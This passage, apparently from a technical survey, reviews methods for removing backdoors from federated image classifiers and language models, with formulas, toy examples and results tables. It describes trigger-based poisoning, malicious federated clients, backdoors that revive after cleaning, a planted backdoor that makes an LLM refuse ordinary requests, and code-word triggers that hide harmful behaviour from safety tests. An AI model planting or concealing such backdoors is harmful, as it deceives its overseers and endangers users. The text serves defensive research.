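$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}$ is low when the model assigns the changed images to class $t$, and the last term keeps the change small and confined to few pixels. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss on unchanged images. It doesn't depend on $\delta$, so for a given model it doesn't affect which trigger the search finds.

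Ten classes make 90 pairs of source and target, too many for a phone to search thoroughly, so the client keeps only the target with the lowest loss for each source class. When federated training ends, the client adds the triggers it found to its own images, keeps the correct labels, and fine-tunes the model on these images and its clean data. The backdoor remains in the model of any client that skips this fine-tuning.

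The tests used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with 40% of clients malicious. Without a defence, an attack that enlarges its updates and one that splits its trigger among several clients each succeeded at least 97% of the time. After patching, the attack success rate was at most 3.9% with IID data and at most 6.4% with uneven data, while clean accuracy fell by no more than 2.4 points. LFighter, a filter that clusters updates, did slightly better with IID data, stopping every attack, but with uneven data the same two attacks succeeded against it at least 98% of the time.

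Patching probably copes with uneven data because each client examines the model without comparing updates. Unlike plain fine-tuning, it also lets a client with no truck images work against a backdoor that targets "truck" without teaching its model to stop predicting trucks altogether. The client searches for a change that makes the model classify its cats as trucks, then trains the model to label the changed images as cats. However, the search assumes a small, localised trigger, and the tests don't show whether it would find a faint wave across the whole image. Both datasets also consist of small grey images that are easy to classify.

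BI-BAU, the cleaning algorithm of Zhu and colleagues, makes a more elaborate search. It follows from their Proposition 1, which calls for cleaning inputs that push the weights back along the backdoor's direction. The defender keeps a frozen copy of the backdoored model and gradually cleans a second copy, which also serves as a stand-in for the clean model that nobody has. For each clean image $x$, the algorithm looks for the change $\delta$ that maximises

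$$-\,\ell_{ce}\big(f_b(x+\delta),\,y_t\big) \;-\; \lambda_1\,\ell_{kd} \;+\; \lambda_2\,\ell_{prior}$$

The first term rewards changes that make the frozen model $f_b$ predict the target class $y_t$. The second, $\ell_{kd}$, penalises changes that stop the copy being cleaned from recognising the original content. The third favours changes that shift the image's features along the direction separating the old head from the current one, which serves as a proxy for the backdoor's direction. The algorithm then trains the copy being cleaned to give the changed image its correct label and repeats the search. Further penalties limit movement in the weights that clean images depend on and encourage it in those that the changed images depend on.

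The two-weight detector shows why such a search tends to find the trigger. A plain stop sign scores −4. Raising the score to 0 requires changing the sign's content, $x$, by a full unit, or adding only 0.4 units of sticker, $s$, because the trigger weight, $b$, is 10. The search must also keep the content recognisable, which favours the sticker further. Training on the result with the label "stop" then reduces $b$ directly.

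On CIFAR-10, BI-BAU lowered the average success rate of eight attacks from 99.6% to 1.4% in ResNet-18 models. This version was not given the target class and searched for changes that moved images out of their own class. The version given the target class did slightly worse, leaving a 4.8% success rate. Average clean accuracy fell from 89.9% to 85.6%. The loss was largest for two attacks that leave the labels correct and mix their features with clean ones, and against one of these, accuracy fell from 88.8% to 78.3%. Results were less even for a vision transformer, where one blended-trigger model's accuracy fell from 95% to 73%.

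Zhu and colleagues tested BI-BAU only on centrally trained models and gave the defender 5% of the clean training data. For CIFAR-10 that is 2,500 images, five times what an average client has in many federated experiments. A server with that much suitable data could run the algorithm unchanged. It is an open question whether a client could run it on 500 images from a few classes, and such a small, unbalanced dataset would presumably make the accuracy loss worse.

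### Subtracting a known attacker's updates

If the server knows who planted the backdoor, it can remove that client's contributions directly. Wu, Zhu and colleagues, in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, subtract everything the attacker added and then repair the damage. With $N$ clients taking part in every round, the first step turns the final model $M_K$ into

$$M'_K = M_K - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{K} \Delta M_{t,i}$$

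where $\Delta M_{t,i}$ is the attacker's update in round $t$. In the earlier example of one federated round, a weight moved from 0.500 to 0.520 after the malicious client sent +0.11. Its share of the average was 0.011, so subtraction gives 0.509. Without that client, the average over the other nine would have moved the weight to 0.510. The formula thus treats the attacker as a participant who sent zeros, because rescaling everyone else's updates would magnify errors when there are few clients.

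Subtracting the attacker's updates does much more damage when they span many rounds. Honest clients started training from models that already contained the attacker's changes, and their updates partly reversed those changes. Suppose the attacker raised a weight by 0.5 in total and honest clients lowered it by 0.3. Subtracting the full 0.5 leaves the weight 0.3 too low. Millions of such errors can make the model nearly useless.

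The server repairs it by distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). The damaged model is the student and the original backdoored model is the teacher. On each unlabelled image $x$, the server minimises

$$T^2\, D_{KL}\big(\sigma(M_K(x)/T)\ \big\Vert\ \sigma(M'_K(x)/T)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns class scores into probabilities, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. A temperature $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, so the student also learns which wrong classes the teacher gives higher probability. The student learns little of a conventional backdoor from the teacher as long as the images contain no trigger.

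Wu and colleagues compared several procedures on IID data split among ten clients, one of them malicious from the first round. The table shows results for CIFAR-10, with a VGG16 network, and for German traffic signs.

| Procedure | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, traffic signs | Clean accuracy, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 84.1% | 96.0% | 99.7% |
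| Further training by the nine honest clients | 94.3% | 84.2% | 86.5% | 99.7% |
| Subtraction only | 0.0% | 32.9% | 0.0% | 11.2% |
| Subtraction, then distillation | 2.2% | 84.8% | 0.0% | 99.2% |
| Subtraction, then further honest training | 0.6% | 84.3% | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| Distillation into a new, random model | 1.7% | 78.6% | 7.5% | 98.3% |
| Retraining without the attacker | 3.8% | 84.3% | 0.0% | 99.6% |

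In the second row, federated fine-tuning on clean data, with the attacker excluded, barely weakened the backdoor on CIFAR-10. Once subtraction had removed the backdoor, the same kind of training on honest clients' data restored the model's accuracy without bringing the backdoor back.

The procedure in the row for a new model doesn't require the attacker's identity. The server needs only unlabelled images and the backdoored model. Accuracy was about 6 points lower than with distillation after subtraction for VGG16 and 11 points lower for MobileNet, a smaller network, but almost the same on MNIST. In these tests, knowing the attacker mostly helped the server preserve accuracy. For several tasks the backdoor was nearly as easy to remove without that knowledge, although with MobileNet the attack success rate ended at 14.7%, compared with 4.4% after subtraction.

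The paper also compares its method with federated pruning. The changes in accuracy and attack success it lists for pruning match the 2020 results to the decimal place. On CIFAR-10, those results came from a federation with four malicious clients in ten, whereas the main subtraction tests had one. Part of subtraction's apparent advantage could therefore come from facing a weaker attack.

Subtraction depends on the server identifying the right client. If a filter wrongly flags an honest hospital, the server deletes the hospital's contribution and keeps the backdoor. The filters that flagged large shares of honest clients on uneven data would be unreliable for this. Subtraction can also fail if the server misses some of the attackers. When four clients each planted a quarter of a combined trigger on MNIST, removing one of them left the full trigger working, but removing two disabled it.

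The server also needs access to each client's updates, which secure aggregation prevents, and must store a running total of them for each client. For a ResNet-18 stored at four bytes per weight, each total takes about 44 megabytes, so the totals take 4.4 gigabytes for 100 clients and would take 44 terabytes for a million phones.

On MNIST, the attack success rate after distillation stayed below 0.2% at every level of data skew from 0.1 to 1.0. However, MNIST is a single easy dataset, and the server's images came from the same overall distribution as the clients'.

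### When the poisoned client cooperates

Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *FedCARE*, tested a backdoor on harder non-IID data. Their method handles requests to delete a client's data, as European privacy law allows. It doesn't subtract past updates, so the server has no history to store. Instead, the client that wants its data forgotten does part of the work, in three stages:

1. The server trains a generator that produces images the global model assigns confidently to each class. This requires no real data.
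2. The departing client changes the model to raise the loss on its own data, while using the generated images to protect what the model knows in general.
3. The remaining clients restore accuracy by training only the head, while the server blocks any movement back towards the old head.

In the second stage, the client computes the gradient on its own data, $g_{\text{tar}}$, and the gradient on the generated images, $g_{\text{ref}}$. It moves in the direction

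$$d = g_{\text{tar}} - \frac{\max\big(0,\ \langle g_{\text{tar}}, g_{\text{ref}}\rangle\big)}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert_2^2}\; g_{\text{ref}}$$

If the two gradients are $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$, moving along the first would also raise the loss on the generated images. The formula removes the part of the first gradient that lies along the second, leaving $(0, 1)$, so a small step makes the model forget the client's data without changing the loss on the generated images.

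In FedCARE's backdoor test, the departing client's data contained triggered images with false labels. Raising the loss on these images directly weakens the link between trigger and target class. SCRUB-FL and BI-BAU try to do the same with imitations of such images. On CIFAR-10 with ten clients and $\alpha = 0.1$, FedCARE reduced the attack success rate to 0% and left clean accuracy at 79.4%, compared with 80.0% for retraining from scratch. FedCARE took 200 seconds and retraining took 7,892.

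These results don't apply to a hostile client, which would have no reason to run the forgetting stage honestly. They are more relevant to an honest client that discovers someone has tampered with its data. A hospital in that position, for example, would still have the poisoned records and would want to help.

The recovery stage mattered a great deal. When Li and colleagues replaced it with ordinary federated averaging, the attack success rate ended at 46%, even though the remaining clients had no triggered images. When they froze the extractor but left out the server's block, the rate was 21%. When they used the block but didn't freeze the extractor, it was 30% in the paper's results table and 37% in its text.

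Ordinary honest training failed to keep the backdoor out here, although it had worked well after subtraction. One possible reason is that subtraction moved the model further from its backdoored state. It reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 33%, so recovery may have led to a new solution. FedCARE deliberately does little damage, so clean training may have returned the model to a nearby solution that still contained the backdoor. The data were also much more uneven here, which could be another reason. Running both methods on the same backdoored model would show which difference matters.

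### Stand-ins for clean data

Several of these methods need images that the server may not have. Distillation can use unlabelled images, and a few bad ones do little harm. On MNIST, Wu and colleagues found that the backdoor stayed out of the repaired model as long as fewer than 10% of the images carried the trigger. Using synthetic images is more error-prone. When Li and colleagues built their generator with batch normalisation, whose statistics are unreliable on uneven data, the attack success rate after the whole procedure was 33.5% instead of 0%.

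Unrelated images are the easiest to collect. In *Detoxification of Poisoned Recognition Models by Fine-tuning with Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025), Takano and Nakamura repaired a federated CIFAR-10 model with 9,940 images from CIFAR-100, which has different classes. They gave each image a flat label, with the same probability for every class, and trained only the model's head. They reasoned that unrelated images often lie near the boundaries between classes, where poisoning biases a model toward one side, and that flat labels should correct this bias.

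Training on the unrelated photographs raised accuracy from 66.5% to 77.9%. Sixty hand-labelled images alone gave 76.9%, and both sets together gave 78.0%. Shifting each unrelated photograph's label towards the classes of similar labelled images gave 78.5%, but that was the best of 19 settings compared on the test images. Training the whole network on the unrelated photographs gained only 0.8 points, probably because the feature extractor learns nothing useful from flat labels.

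None of this shows that the method removes a backdoor. The attacker subtly altered some training images so that the model would confuse two classes. The attack used no trigger, so Takano and Nakamura had no attack success rate to measure. Training only the head also can't remove a backdoor whose features are mixed with those of the target class.

Unrelated images could still help against a backdoor with separate features. Clean traffic signs never activate the detector's sticker feature, but a random photograph might do so faintly. Suppose one has $x = 0$, since it shows neither sign, and $s = 0.2$. The model gives it a score of 2, which corresponds to 88% confidence that it shows a speed-limit sign. A flat label sets the target at 50%, so the gradient for $b$ is $0.38 \times 0.2$, or about 0.076, which is 15 times the pull of weight decay in the same model. This is only a calculation on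 a toy model, but testing the idea would take little compute, and the same experiment would show whether SCRUB-FL needs its generators.

The table lists what each method requires and the conditions under which researchers tested it.

| Method | What it needs | Who runs it | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated pruning | Clients' rankings of quiet neurons, and a small validation set or clients' accuracy reports | Clients and server | Federated MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with small networks |
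| SCRUB-FL | Malicious clients that train their generators honestly, and 500 clean images at the server | Clients during training, then the server | Federated CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, 20% to 40% of clients malicious |
| Client-side patching | Each client's own clean images, and a small trigger | Each client for itself | Federated MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 40% of clients malicious |
| BI-BAU | 5% of the clean training data | Whoever holds the model and the data | Centrally trained models only |
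| Subtraction and distillation | The attacker's identity, the total of its updates, and unlabelled images | Server | Federated image and text tasks, mostly IID, usually one attacker among ten clients |
| FedCARE | The poisoned client's identity, data and cooperation | That client, the server and the remaining clients | Backdoor test on federated CIFAR-10 at $\alpha = 0.1$, with ten clients |
| Head-only detoxification | Unrelated images, and optionally a few labelled ones | Server | Federated CIFAR-10 with five clients, poisoned without a trigger |

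## When a backdoor counts as removed

Researchers usually judge a cleaning method by the attack success rate that remains for the trigger they planted. A low rate means only that this trigger no longer works on the current model. Two other standards are whether the backdoor stays gone after a little more training and whether the model behaves like one that was never poisoned. A model can meet one of these three standards while failing another.

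### Agreement with a never-poisoned model

Zhu and colleagues give the strictest definition. Let $f_c$ be the model after it has learned only the clean task, and let $f_u$ be the model after it has also learned the backdoor and then gone through cleaning. Cleaning achieves complete unlearning if

$$f_u(x) = f_c(x)\ \text{ for all } x \in X_c, \qquad f_u(x) = f_c(x)\ \text{ for all } x \in X_b$$

where $X_c$ is a set of clean inputs and $X_b$ a set of triggered ones. In terms of the drift that measures forgetting, the total squared drift from $f_c$ to $f_u$ must be zero on both sets. On ordinary images, the poisoning and the cleaning together must leave no mark. On triggered images, the model must give whatever answer it would have given without the attack, mistakes included.

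A cleaned detector that misclassified every stop sign with a sticker as a warning sign would have an attack success rate of zero but still fail this definition. A rate can also be suspiciously low. After Wu and colleagues subtracted the attacker's updates, their CIFAR-10 model had a lower attack success rate than one retrained without the attacker, but it had also lost most of its accuracy.

A defender can't test a model against the definition, because $f_c$ doesn't exist, but researchers can train a substitute. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) gave each backdoored model a twin trained with the same recipe and random seed but at most ten poisoned images, because the benchmark software doesn't run with none. Even two training runs without an attacker never produce models that agree on every image, so any practical version of the definition needs some tolerance. The operator of a real federation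 would have to repeat the whole training without the malicious client to make the twin, and cleaning is supposed to avoid that retraining.

The definition also compares only outputs, not weights, so a model can satisfy it and still be easy to poison again. Suppose the traffic-sign detector stores its trigger weight as a product, $b = b_1 b_2$, as a two-layer network might, with $b_1 = 2$ and $b_2 = 5$. If the defender sets $b_1$ to 0, the detector scores every sign exactly as a never-poisoned one with the same $a$ would, but $b_2$ is still 5. Training it on stickered stop signs labelled "speed limit", with a learning rate of 0.1 and $a$ held at 4, restores the backdoor in two steps. The same training takes about 40 steps to create the backdoor in a never-poisoned detector with $b_1 = 0$ and $b_2 = 0.1$, which gives identical scores at the start.

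### How quickly a cleaned model relearns

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, measured this difference in real networks. They use the term post-purification robustness for a cleaned model's resistance to the backdoor's return. They trained each cleaned model for five passes on 1,000 images, one to ten of which carried the trigger and the false label, then measured the attack success rate again. The table gives the range over four attacks on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and a poisoning rate of 5%.

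| Model | Attack success before the test | Attack success after it |
|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.6% to 0.9% | 0.2% to 8.1% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 0.3% to 4.2% | 55% to 100% |
| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | 2.0% to 4.8% | 72% to 100% |
| Feature Shift Tuning | 0.4% to 0.8% | 86% to 100% |
| Fine-tuning on reconstructed triggers | 0.0% to 2.6% | 69% to 100% |
| Fine-tuning on the real trigger, correctly labelled | 0.5% to 3.4% | 0.4% to 4.9% |

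Feature Shift Tuning, which the same group proposed a year earlier, reduced the success rate of all four attacks to below 1% but then lost nearly all of its effect. It forces the head to a new position, and the extractor presumably still held enough of the trigger feature for a few examples to reconnect it to the head. Min and colleagues also showed that an attacker can revive a backdoor without changing the weights, by further altering triggered inputs. This raised attack success by 66 points on average in cleaned models but had little effect on models that had never been poisoned.

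The never-poisoned row is essential because enough poisoned examples will teach any model a backdoor. Min and colleagues therefore kept the number small, since ten images with the patch trigger instead of five would have raised the rate considerably in a clean model too. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, ran a similar test on small add-on modules for language models. Most cleaned modules went from 0% to at least 92% after one pass over five poisoned examples. By the second pass, though, a never-poisoned base model was also at 100%, so only the first-pass results distinguish a dormant backdoor from a new one.

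A relearning test is hard to interpret without a never-poisoned model for comparison. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), 50 poisoned samples were enough to restore high attack success after two pruning methods, while attack success returned more slowly after the paper's own method. The paper compared these methods with an uncleaned model but not with a never-poisoned one, so its own method may have removed the backdoor completely or only partly.

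When Zhu and colleagues repeated the relearning test in 2026 on three leading methods, attack success rose above 80% in most cases, but not in clean models. In their fuller results, however, which cover four methods and ten attacks, average attack success after relearning ranged from 51% to 78%, and only 15 of the 40 combinations exceeded 80%. With adversarial neuron pruning, the patch backdoor's success rate after relearning was only 3.6%, although it had returned to 100% with the same method in 2024. Pruning lowered clean accuracy by almost four points in the later experiment and by 0.3 in the earlier one, so it probably removed much more of the network in the later one. BI-BAU had the lowest average attack success, at 12%.

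A cleaned model's internal responses also don't reliably show whether the backdoor is gone. Zhu and colleagues scored, from 0 to 1, how closely a cleaned model's internal responses to the backdoor resemble those of the backdoored model. For the patch trigger, the pruned model scored 0.62, which suggests that much of the backdoor remained, yet it hardly relapsed. A model cleaned by shared adversarial unlearning, which trains on inputs that fool both the original and the cleaned model, scored only 0.17 but relapsed to 97%.

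### Path-Aware Minimization

Min and colleagues looked for the cause by blending the weights of the backdoored model with those of each cleaned one. Halfway between the two, the attack success rate was back above 20% for most cleaning methods. For the model fine-tuned on the real trigger, it was at most 2% and stayed low until the blend was more than 80% backdoored model. They concluded that ordinary cleaning stops as soon as the attack fails, when the weights are still close to values at which it works.

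Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization, computes each training step from a position slightly closer to the backdoored model:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(f\Big(x;\ \theta + \rho\,\frac{\theta_b - \theta}{\lVert \theta_b - \theta\rVert_2}\Big),\ y\right)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the current weights, $\theta_b$ is the backdoored model's weights, and $\rho$ is the length of the step back. The examples are clean images and images carrying an estimated trigger, all correctly labelled.

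In the original two-weight detector, suppose cleaning has reduced $b$ from 10 to 3 while $a$ is still 4. A stickered stop sign scores −1, so the model already classifies it correctly, and the gradient for $b$ is only 0.27. With $\rho = 2$, the method computes the gradient at $b = 5$, where the sign scores +1 and the gradient is 0.73, and applies that gradient to the current weights. Training continues to push $b$ down until the model would classify the sign correctly even with $b$ raised by 2.

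On CIFAR-10, this kept attack success between 2.7% and 8.3% after the relearning test and lowered clean accuracy by about two points. With fine-tuning on reconstructed triggers alone, attack success had risen back to at least 69%, so the step back accounted for most of the improvement. On Tiny-ImageNet, attack success averaged 7.5%, although the paper's summary gives a rate below 4.5% for every dataset. Cleaning also lowered accuracy there by almost five points.

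The defender has the backdoored model, so the method can compute the direction back to it exactly. But it can only estimate the trigger, and the correction is only as good as that estimate. If the estimated images contain a tenth of the real sticker signal, so that $s = 0.1$, the gradient for $b$ in the example falls from 0.73 to about 0.003. Zhu and colleagues argue that the method fails when backdoor and clean features are mixed because the reconstruction can't separate them. In their test, four such attacks returned to between 70% and 83%, while four others stayed at or below 20%.

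A poor estimate may not be the whole explanation. The simple patch backdoor also returned to 58% in their experiment, compared with 3.9% in the original experiment. Even fine-tuning on the real trigger failed once, when a backdoor whose trigger imitates a reflection in glass returned to 71%. Zhu and colleagues report no figure for a never-poisoned model on that attack, and such a model might have learned the reflection just as fast.

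### If the malicious client is still enrolled

These experiments required someone to supply poisoned examples. If a federation resumes training after cleaning, a malicious client that is still enrolled can supply them whenever the server selects it. Its updates would be of the same kind that implanted the backdoor, and restoring the backdoor might take fewer of them than implanting it did.

This is an inference from centrally trained models. No one seems to have cleaned a federated model, resumed training with the attacker present, and compared the backdoor's return with what happens in a model that was never poisoned. The nearest evidence comes from pruning experiments by Wu and colleagues, in which malicious clients took part in the fine-tuning after pruning. That fine-tuning raised the final attack success rate on two datasets but lowered it on MNIST.

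Relapse could be slower in a federation than in the laboratory test because the server averages each malicious update with honest ones, but the attacker gets more than one attempt. One example in the toy model of accumulation and decay has one malicious client among 20, an erasure rate of 0.01, and a backdoor that works above a strength of 0.25. If cleaning leaves a strength of 0.2, the backdoor works again after two rounds, compared with six if cleaning leaves nothing. The toy model omits dormant weights such as $b_2$, which would shorten the wait further.

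Even complete unlearning only returns the federation to its state before the attack, so the same client could succeed again. Excluding that client is necessary, but its past updates have already shaped the global model and everything honest clients later trained from it. *FedTrident* (2026), a defence for federated models that classify road conditions, therefore excludes the client and also subtracts its accumulated contribution. If the server can't identify the attacker, it would have to keep screening updates and repeat the cleaning, much as a client that cleans its private copy must do after every download.

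### Accuracy lost in single classes

A cleaned model should also still perform its original task, and overall clean accuracy is a poor measure of this. Song and colleagues compared each class's accuracy before and after repair, using only repaired models with an attack success rate of at most 10%. The table shows some of their results. The warping trigger bends the image slightly, and the input-dependent trigger differs from image to image.

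| Dataset and trigger | Method | Change in overall accuracy | Change in the worst-hit class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | Plain fine-tuning | −0.6 points | −2.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, patch | Adversarial neuron pruning | −1.2 | −15.5 |
| CIFAR-100, patch | Plain fine-tuning | −0.6 | −13.7 |
| CIFAR-100, patch | Adversarial neuron pruning | −1.9 | −52.0 |
| CIFAR-100, warping | Adversarial neuron pruning | +2.2 | −16.7 |
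| CIFAR-100, input-dependent | Distance-Driven Detoxification | +0.7 | −25.0 |

Averaging hides these losses. With 100 equally common classes, a 52-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.52 points. Gains in other classes can offset that drop, so overall accuracy can rise while one class loses a quarter of its accuracy.

Some of the smaller losses may be due to chance. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, and picking the worst of 100 classes favours those that lost accuracy by chance. If ten images in every class switched at random between right and wrong, we would expect the worst class to lose about 8 points. That could explain much of the 13.7-point loss under plain fine-tuning, but not a loss of 52 points.

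For a federation, the loss that matters to client $i$ depends on its own mix of classes:

$$\text{change for client } i = \sum_c q_{i,c}\,R_c$$

where $q_{i,c}$ is the share of class $c$ in the client's data and $R_c$ is the change in that class's accuracy. Take the pruned CIFAR-10 model, whose worst-hit class was the target class in every repetition, and suppose that class is "truck". A client with 330 trucks among its 500 images, which is typical of the largest class at $\alpha = 0.1$, would lose about 10 points. A client with no trucks would gain about 0.4, assuming the other classes changed equally. The server would report a loss of 1.2. Song and colleagues worked with centrally trained models, so these client figures are a calculation, but any client that holds mainly the damaged class would face a similar gap.

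The server can't protect such clients by watching the target class alone. In 36 of 48 combinations of dataset, attack and method, the target class was never the worst hit. Different methods also tended to damage different classes. As a practical check, clients could test the model on their own data before and after cleaning and report the difference, although a malicious client could misreport it.

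The published cost of cleaning has another flaw, which Xu and colleagues exposed by running the same methods on the never-poisoned twins. Plain fine-tuning cost a backdoored model 1.0 points and its twin 0.1. I-BAU, which trains the model against adversarial inputs, cost 3.9 and 5.7. A server that cleans on mere suspicion should care about both numbers. If a model has a backdoor with probability $p$, the expected cost is

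$$(1-p)\,c_{\text{twin}} + p\,c_{\text{backdoored}}$$

At $p = 0.1$, that is 0.2 points for fine-tuning and 5.5 for I-BAU. Apparent gains need the same check. Some benchmark models had trained at a constant learning rate, and fine-tuning raised accuracy by about two points even in their counterparts that were never poisoned.

### Success thresholds

In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux and colleagues counted a defence as successful if it left an attack success rate below 50%. Song and colleagues required at most 10%, and Xu and colleagues at most 5%. The same result may therefore count as a success in one paper and a failure in another. Fenaux and colleagues call three combinations of screening and cleaning undefeated, but none of them would meet Song and colleagues' 10% limit.

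Xu and colleagues tested plain fine-tuning against a patch backdoor in two set-ups. In the first, the average attack success rate after fine-tuning was 1.5%, and the backdoor counted as removed from all 11 models under the 5% rule. In the second, the average was 37%, and only one model in eight met the rule. Fine-tuning would count as successful in both set-ups under a 50% standard applied to the averages.

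The lenient threshold of 50% has some use in measuring durability, because it marks when an attack stops working more often than not. It is hard to defend as a test of removal. The never-poisoned CIFAR-10 twins that Xu and colleagues accepted as controls scored between 0.6% and 4.5%, so 5% is just above the highest control rate and 50% is more than ten times that rate. The right figure will differ for other datasets and triggers, which is a reason to report the never-poisoned model's rate alongside the cleaned model's. The lenient threshold also appears in tests of whether an attacker can revive a backdoor by altering the triggered inputs. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) reports that its method kept the revived attack below 50% in half of the scenarios tested, so in the rest the attack still worked at least half the time.

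A strict threshold for removal needs to be paired with a minimum accuracy, because a ruined model easily passes the threshold. In tests by Xu and colleagues, anti-backdoor learning met the 5% rule on all 11 models with a patch backdoor, but it also lowered the accuracy of their never-poisoned counterparts by 33 points.

In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found no common practice for metrics, attacks or set-ups. More than 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and few papers reported how a defence affects a model with no backdoor. For now, a reader comparing two cleaning methods has to apply one threshold to the raw attack success rates of both, and even then the two papers may have used different models and attacks.

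## Language models fine-tuned by many parties

Most experiments so far used image classifiers, where a backdoor produces one wrong label and the last layer is small enough to replace. Federations also fine-tune large language models, usually on requests paired with good answers (instruction tuning). Some cleaning methods don't transfer to these models, because the clients train different weights and the output is text.

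### Adapters

Few clients could train every weight of a large language model, or send them all over a network each round. They usually train adapters instead, which are small matrices added to the model's own. *ProtegoFed* (2026) describes low-rank adaptation (LoRA) as the mainstream method in federated instruction tuning. All clients start from the same pre-trained model, the base model, and keep its weights frozen. In place of a frozen weight matrix $W_0$, the adapted model uses

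$$W = W_0 + k\,BA$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow, $A$ is short and wide, and $k$ is a fixed scaling factor. Clients train and send only $A$ and $B$. The rank is the number of columns in $B$, which equals the number of rows in $A$. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank is 32, a client trains 262,144 weights instead of 16.8 million.

When clients train only an adapter, any backdoor they plant is entirely in the adapter. The server can delete the adapter and recover the base model exactly, but it then loses everything the federation has learned. Deleting the adapter doesn't remove a backdoor that was already in the base model when the federation downloaded it.

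Adapters also make it harder to subtract a known attacker's updates. Servers commonly average the $A$ matrices and the $B$ matrices separately, and multiplying the two averages doesn't generally give the average of the clients' products $BA$. If one client sends $B = 1$ and $A = 1$ and another sends $B = 3$ and $A = 3$, the average of their products is 5, but the product of the averages is 4. So one client's effect on the final weights depends on what the others sent.

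A language model's head, its last layer, is too large for a client with a few hundred examples to retrain after re-initialising it. The layer gives a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. In Llama 2 7B, with 32,000 tokens and 4,096 features, it has 131 million weights. Filling it with random numbers would leave the model unable to write.

A language model outputs text, so the attacker chooses a behaviour instead of a target class, and the attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts that produce that behaviour. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée et al., 2026) studies a backdoor that makes a model refuse ordinary requests, which a user could mistake for caution. Sixteen participants, one of them malicious, exchanged adapters without a server. By the last round, the attack success rate in the worst-affected honest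 participant's model was 78%, compared with a refusal rate of 5% in a run without an attacker. The two runs looked almost the same for the first twelve rounds, so an early test would have missed the backdoor. The paper's defence screens adapters before averaging them, and it kept the average attack success rate among the attacker's neighbours at or below 2.2%. It doesn't clean an adapter that already contains the backdoor.

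### Harmful examples without a trigger

Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, repaired a federated language model after training, but the harmful behavior they targeted did not depend on a trigger. Ten clients, three of them malicious, trained adapters for Llama 2 7B over 100 rounds, and the server picked three clients per round. Each client held 500 examples, which were ordinary conversations for honest clients and harmful requests paired with harmful answers for malicious ones. The global model then answered many harmful requests that it would otherwise have refused.

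Six filters and robust aggregation rules barely helped. Ye and colleagues explain that honest and malicious examples teach a similar lesson, which is to answer in detail without refusing, so the updates look alike. Their server therefore left the updates alone and repaired the finished model:

1. It prompted a language model to write both harmful and ordinary requests.
2. It had the same model answer them, with a safety reminder attached to the harmful ones.
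3. It fine-tuned the global adapter on 1,000 of these examples for 500 steps.

The server could use either an outside model or the damaged global model itself to write the data. It could also skip the first two steps and take examples from an existing dataset. The table shows what percentage of the answers to harmful requests an automatic judge rated safe. LMSYS-Chat and WildChat are collections of real conversations with chatbots, and BeaverTails is a public safety dataset that includes harmful answers.

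| Honest data | Malicious data | No attack | Attack | Best filter | Repair, existing data | Repair, outside model | Repair, own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails | 66.2% | 26.0% | 27.9% | 44.2% | 84.2% | 72.9% |
| WildChat | BeaverTails | 43.3% | 12.3% | 14.0% | 17.5% | 82.1% | 57.7% |
| LMSYS-Chat | Machine-written | 66.2% | 11.4% | 16.7% | 34.3% | 83.1% | 72.7% |
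| WildChat | Machine-written | 43.3% | 5.8% | 10.2% | 13.3% | 72.5% | 62.1% |

After repair with machine-written data, the models were safer than models from federations without an attacker. The repair seems to work mainly as ordinary safety training, which these models had lacked. With data from the outside model, it also raised the safety score of a WildChat model that nobody had attacked from 43% to 75%. Helpfulness, scored out of ten, fell by at most 0.3 points with the outside model's data and at most 0.4 with the global model's own data.

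The main test put the filters at a disadvantage because they had only three updates to compare in each round, and malicious clients would have sent most of them in about 18% of rounds. But in federations of 50 and 100 clients, the two filters tested there raised the share of safe answers by less than six percentage points.

These results are from 2024 and use an old model. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on newer models. When three in ten clients were malicious, the share of safe answers from Llama 3.1 8B fell from 76% to 15% on the first pair of datasets in the table, and the best standard filter raised it only to 21%. A simple classifier, trained beforehand on labelled honest and malicious adapter updates, raised it to between 66% and 77%, depending on the version. Malicious updates evidently differ from honest ones, but the server needs examples to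 learn the difference. The version that scored 66% uses only each client's final update. The better versions also use intermediate updates, or a separate adapter that the client trains only for inspection, and a malicious client might falsify either.

### What a trigger changes

The harm that Ye and colleagues repaired appears on ordinary prompts, so a server can ask the model harmful questions, count the unsafe answers and continue fine-tuning until few remain. The damaged model gives safe answers a low probability, so the loss on corrective examples is high and training on them acts directly on the harm. In the toy traffic-sign detector, the equivalent would be an attack on the weight $a$, which every plain sign uses, whereas $b$ gets no gradient without a sticker.

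If the malicious clients had taught the model to answer harmful requests only when a code word appeared, the model would have refused the server's test questions, and the corrective examples would have corrected little. A high safety score would then not measure how the model behaves when someone uses the code word.

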